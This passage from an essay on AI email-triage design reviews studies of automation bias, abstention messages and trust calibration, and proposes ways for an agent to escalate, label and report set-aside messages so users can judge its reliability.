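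What users learn about an agent from quarantine depends on whether they read its digests. Someone who reads every digest sees both the junk and the occasional important letter, and can judge whether the agent was right to hold them, but a user who never opens the digests sees no more than they would under demotion. Many people rarely check their spam folder, so an organisation can't assume that its users have learned how reliable its quarantine is.

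Escalation also gives the user incomplete evidence. The user soon learns how often alerts are worth reading, and so how readily to comply with them. But alerts don't cover the items that the agent was confident enough to file without asking, such as the law firm's letter in the two-class sketch. The user needs to see some of those items too to know how far to rely on the agent's silence.

### Learning depends on feedback

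Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn from an AI's record when nobody tells them whether the AI was right. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the third of four experiments, the model argued for the correct answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. The researchers told only half the students the correct answer after each conversation.

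In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the model always argued for the wrong answer to a question the student had already answered correctly. Students' average confidence in those correct answers was 95%. The table shows how often the model changed the student's mind.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
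| Students didn't learn them | 38% | 48% |

When students got feedback, they followed the model with the good record about three times as often as the one with the bad record. Without feedback, they followed the one with the bad record slightly more often, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. Without feedback, students agreed with the model about 90% of the time, whether its earlier answers had been all correct, half correct or all wrong. These students rated the consistently wrong model as making more mistakes than the consistently correct one, but they followed its advice just as often. Even with feedback, students agreed with the consistently wrong model 61% of the time.

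The 67% also shows that trust can mislead users even when the model has earned it. On the fifth question, those students gave up a correct answer because the model had been right before. Similarly, a user whose agent has sorted thousands of familiar emails correctly has good reason to trust it with newsletters, but could extend that trust to the first letter from a law firm, which the agent's record gives little reason to do.

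Jones and colleagues studied advice, not sorting, so applying their results to triage is an inference. The students in their study saw every argument and could compare it with what they knew. A user whose agent demotes a letter doesn't see even that much, so learning from experience is probably harder. Escalation is closer to the feedback condition, because the user opens the letter and usually finds out whether it matters.

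Ventura and colleagues also found that seeing more cases didn't by itself bring people's trust closer to an AI's accuracy. They asked 418 adults in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, and the participants never learned which assessments were correct.

### When the agent says it can't judge

An agent that escalates an item because it can't judge its importance is abstaining. Designers usually assume that the person then decides as they would have without the agent. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

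The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, which can occur together: pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. Each clinician therefore made three treatment decisions per patient.

Every clinician began with three patients and no AI. For the next six patients, 125 clinicians saw an AI's score for all three causes. The other 134 saw scores for only some causes and the message "the model defers to you" for the rest. Jabbour and colleagues already knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of all withheld predictions, because no real system would choose perfectly.

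These are the results for the decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld:

| | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI's predictions were wrong, clinicians gave more unneeded treatments and missed more needed ones. When the AI abstained instead, unneeded treatments fell almost to the level seen without the AI, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as they did with wrong predictions. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, they missed 11 more than they had without the AI, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy also remained lower with abstention than without the AI (55% against 62%), but that difference could be chance.

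Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating this condition may do more harm than overtreating it, so undertreatment is the wrong error for a triage designer to increase.

The clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as "probably nothing". Suppose the screen shows a high score for pneumonia, a low one for lung disease and no score for heart failure. A clinician might reason that the AI would have mentioned heart failure if it had seen signs of it, and prescribe only antibiotics. To prevent this, Jabbour and colleagues required clinicians to tick a box before continuing, confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Clinicians might still have forgotten this several patients later.

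Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the causes with scores came to mind more easily than the one without. This would lead to the same mistake even if the clinician understood the message. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Clinicians rated the patients as slightly harder to treat when the AI abstained, so they didn't take the message as a sign that the case was easy.

Research on cancer screening provides some support for the first explanation. In *The message matters*, people missed more cancers when a detection program displayed "No Recall" than when it displayed "Recall". But "No Recall" is an explicit all-clear, whereas the clinicians had to infer one.

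The effect may weaken with experience. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points when the AI abstained, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, either of which could explain the difference.

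The study took place online with written cases, so clinicians might take more care with real patients. Everyone saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with the later cases.

### Why announcing the deferral helped in another study

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, got a more encouraging result. They showed 198 people 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80, and its own guess was right for exactly half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with the AI's guess, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, and 20 with both.

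Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note about the deferral. Bondi and colleagues think the note made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate more, though they didn't measure how long anyone looked.

Showing the AI's guess made people less accurate overall. Compared with no message, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. The AI tended to make mistakes on the same photographs that people found difficult, so participants were least sure of themselves, and easier to mislead, when the AI was wrong.

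The two tasks differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Bondi's participants had one question to answer about each photograph, and when the AI withheld its guess, nothing else on the screen suggested an answer. Jabbour's clinicians had three questions, and the AI often answered some of them, so a clinician might see a blank next to two scores and compare them.

The studies also made different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared a note with no note among people who already knew that an AI was involved, whereas Jabbour and colleagues compared an AI that abstained with no AI. An accuracy of 61.9% doesn't show whether participants missed fewer animals or reported fewer that weren't there. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise.

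A single notification about the law firm's letter resembles the photograph task, because the user has one message and one question. A digest that labels most messages "important" or "routine" and leaves a few unlabelled resembles the clinicians' screen. I therefore expect users to overlook important letters more often in the digest, although none of these studies tested email.

### When users notice a missed warning

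*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) offers some evidence of what happens when an agent fails to warn its user. In the study, 450 people used an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat. A separate program checked each message for information the user wanted to keep private and warned the user if it found any. It missed 61 of the 377 messages that revealed such information.

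The agent could reveal private information only if it had full access to the user's details. Among people whose agent had this access, 56 experienced at least one missed warning and 92 had none. Those with a missed warning rated their trust 0.58 points lower on a seven-point scale than those without one.

This finding is exploratory. Zhang and colleagues didn't choose at random who would experience a missed warning, so the messages may have differed in other ways. They also compared six measures and found a significant difference only in trust, which would not be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. Only three people in the study received a needless warning, so the results can't show whether misses damage trust more than false alarms do.

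The users could also notice the leak by reading the messages the agent sent. But if an agent demotes a letter and the user never finds it, the demotion does not lower the user's trust.

### Design measures with some evidence

Zhang and colleagues compared agents that asked for approval before every message, agents that never asked, and agents that asked only when a checking program found a risk. Among people whose agent had full access to their details, those whose agent asked only about risks trusted it more than those whose agent always asked. They also felt more in control, although they had fewer chances to intervene.

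People whose agent asked selectively were also the most likely to recognise a leak. Of this group, 68% did, compared with 62% of those whose agent always asked and 58% of those whose agent never asked. With about 150 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but they give designers some reason to expect users to pay more attention to a few well-chosen questions than to constant ones.

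Choosing the questions well is the hard part. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same messages through other models, GPT-5.5 missed only seven leaks but raised 106 needless warnings, while the program in the experiment raised three. Nobody has yet shown whether users would trust GPT-5.5 or that program more appropriately.

Hiding the agent's guess when it defers also has some support, from the photograph experiment. For the law firm's letter, the notification would give the sender and the deadline but leave out "probably advertising". A related method is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance.

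The evidence for telling users about an agent's limitations is weaker. Ventura and colleagues gave participants one of five introductions to the skin-lesion AI. One showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual assessments matched the AI's performance, and it had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. The particular set of 15 lesions people saw mattered considerably more than the introduction they read.

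The AI in that study also displayed a reliability score, based on how closely each photograph resembled its training data. The score is very similar to a novelty warning in a mailbox. But every participant saw it, so the study can't show whether it helped.

### Measures that are still proposals

A notification could explain why the agent escalated the item. Users might then be less likely to read the item as "probably nothing", if the agent states plainly what it doesn't know: "You have no earlier mail from this firm, and it wants a reply in ten days. I can't tell whether it matters." None of these experiments compared a detailed reason with a bare statement that the agent couldn't decide.

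Including a reason with each alert would also let users judge different kinds of alert separately. Suppose an agent sends ten alerts a week about bills, nine of them useful, and ten about unfamiliar senders, of which one in 50 is useful. If all the alerts look alike, the user learns that 46% are worth reading and may start to ignore the ones about bills. If the alerts include reasons, the user can respond to bills at once and read the alerts about unfamiliar senders in the evening.

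The agent could also report how many items it has set aside. This reminds users how much they are leaving to it, but "38 unfamiliar messages set aside this week" would read the same whether none of them mattered or five did. A user could easily take the number as proof that the agent is working well. The report would be more useful if it added that nobody has opened 31 of the messages and that the earliest deadline is Friday.

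*Published audit results* would supply the missing feedback about demoted items. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback matters, but their students received it immediately after each answer, whereas an audit usually produces one figure for thousands of items. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that observed accuracy often influences people more than stated accuracy. A company might therefore do better to show users examples from their own mail as well as a percentage.

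Examples can also mislead, since Müller's participants reacted strongly to a single dangerous miss. If an audit checks 300 demoted messages and finds one that mattered, the agent could show the user that message and say that the other 299 didn't matter. It should also estimate the share of all important messages that it missed.

Finally, designers could let *users set the threshold* for escalation. Users know their own stakes best, but they will probably adjust the threshold in response to the errors they see, which are mostly false alarms. In the earlier example, it was best to escalate any letter with at least a 5.6% chance of being important. About 94% of the letters just above that threshold will be unimportant, even if the agent works perfectly.

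A user who doesn't know this may decide that the agent is too nervous and double the threshold. Doing so three times would raise it to about 45%. A letter with a 40% chance of being important would then go to the digest, at an expected loss of 20 minutes instead of 3. The user would notice that the interruptions had stopped but wouldn't notice this loss.

Before the user confirms a new setting, the agent could show the trade-off by listing the messages from the past month that it would no longer have escalated, so the user can check whether any mattered. Unfamiliar mail needs its own setting because the agent has no reliable probability to compare with a threshold. This setting would let the user choose between an immediate alert, a digest and a low rank.
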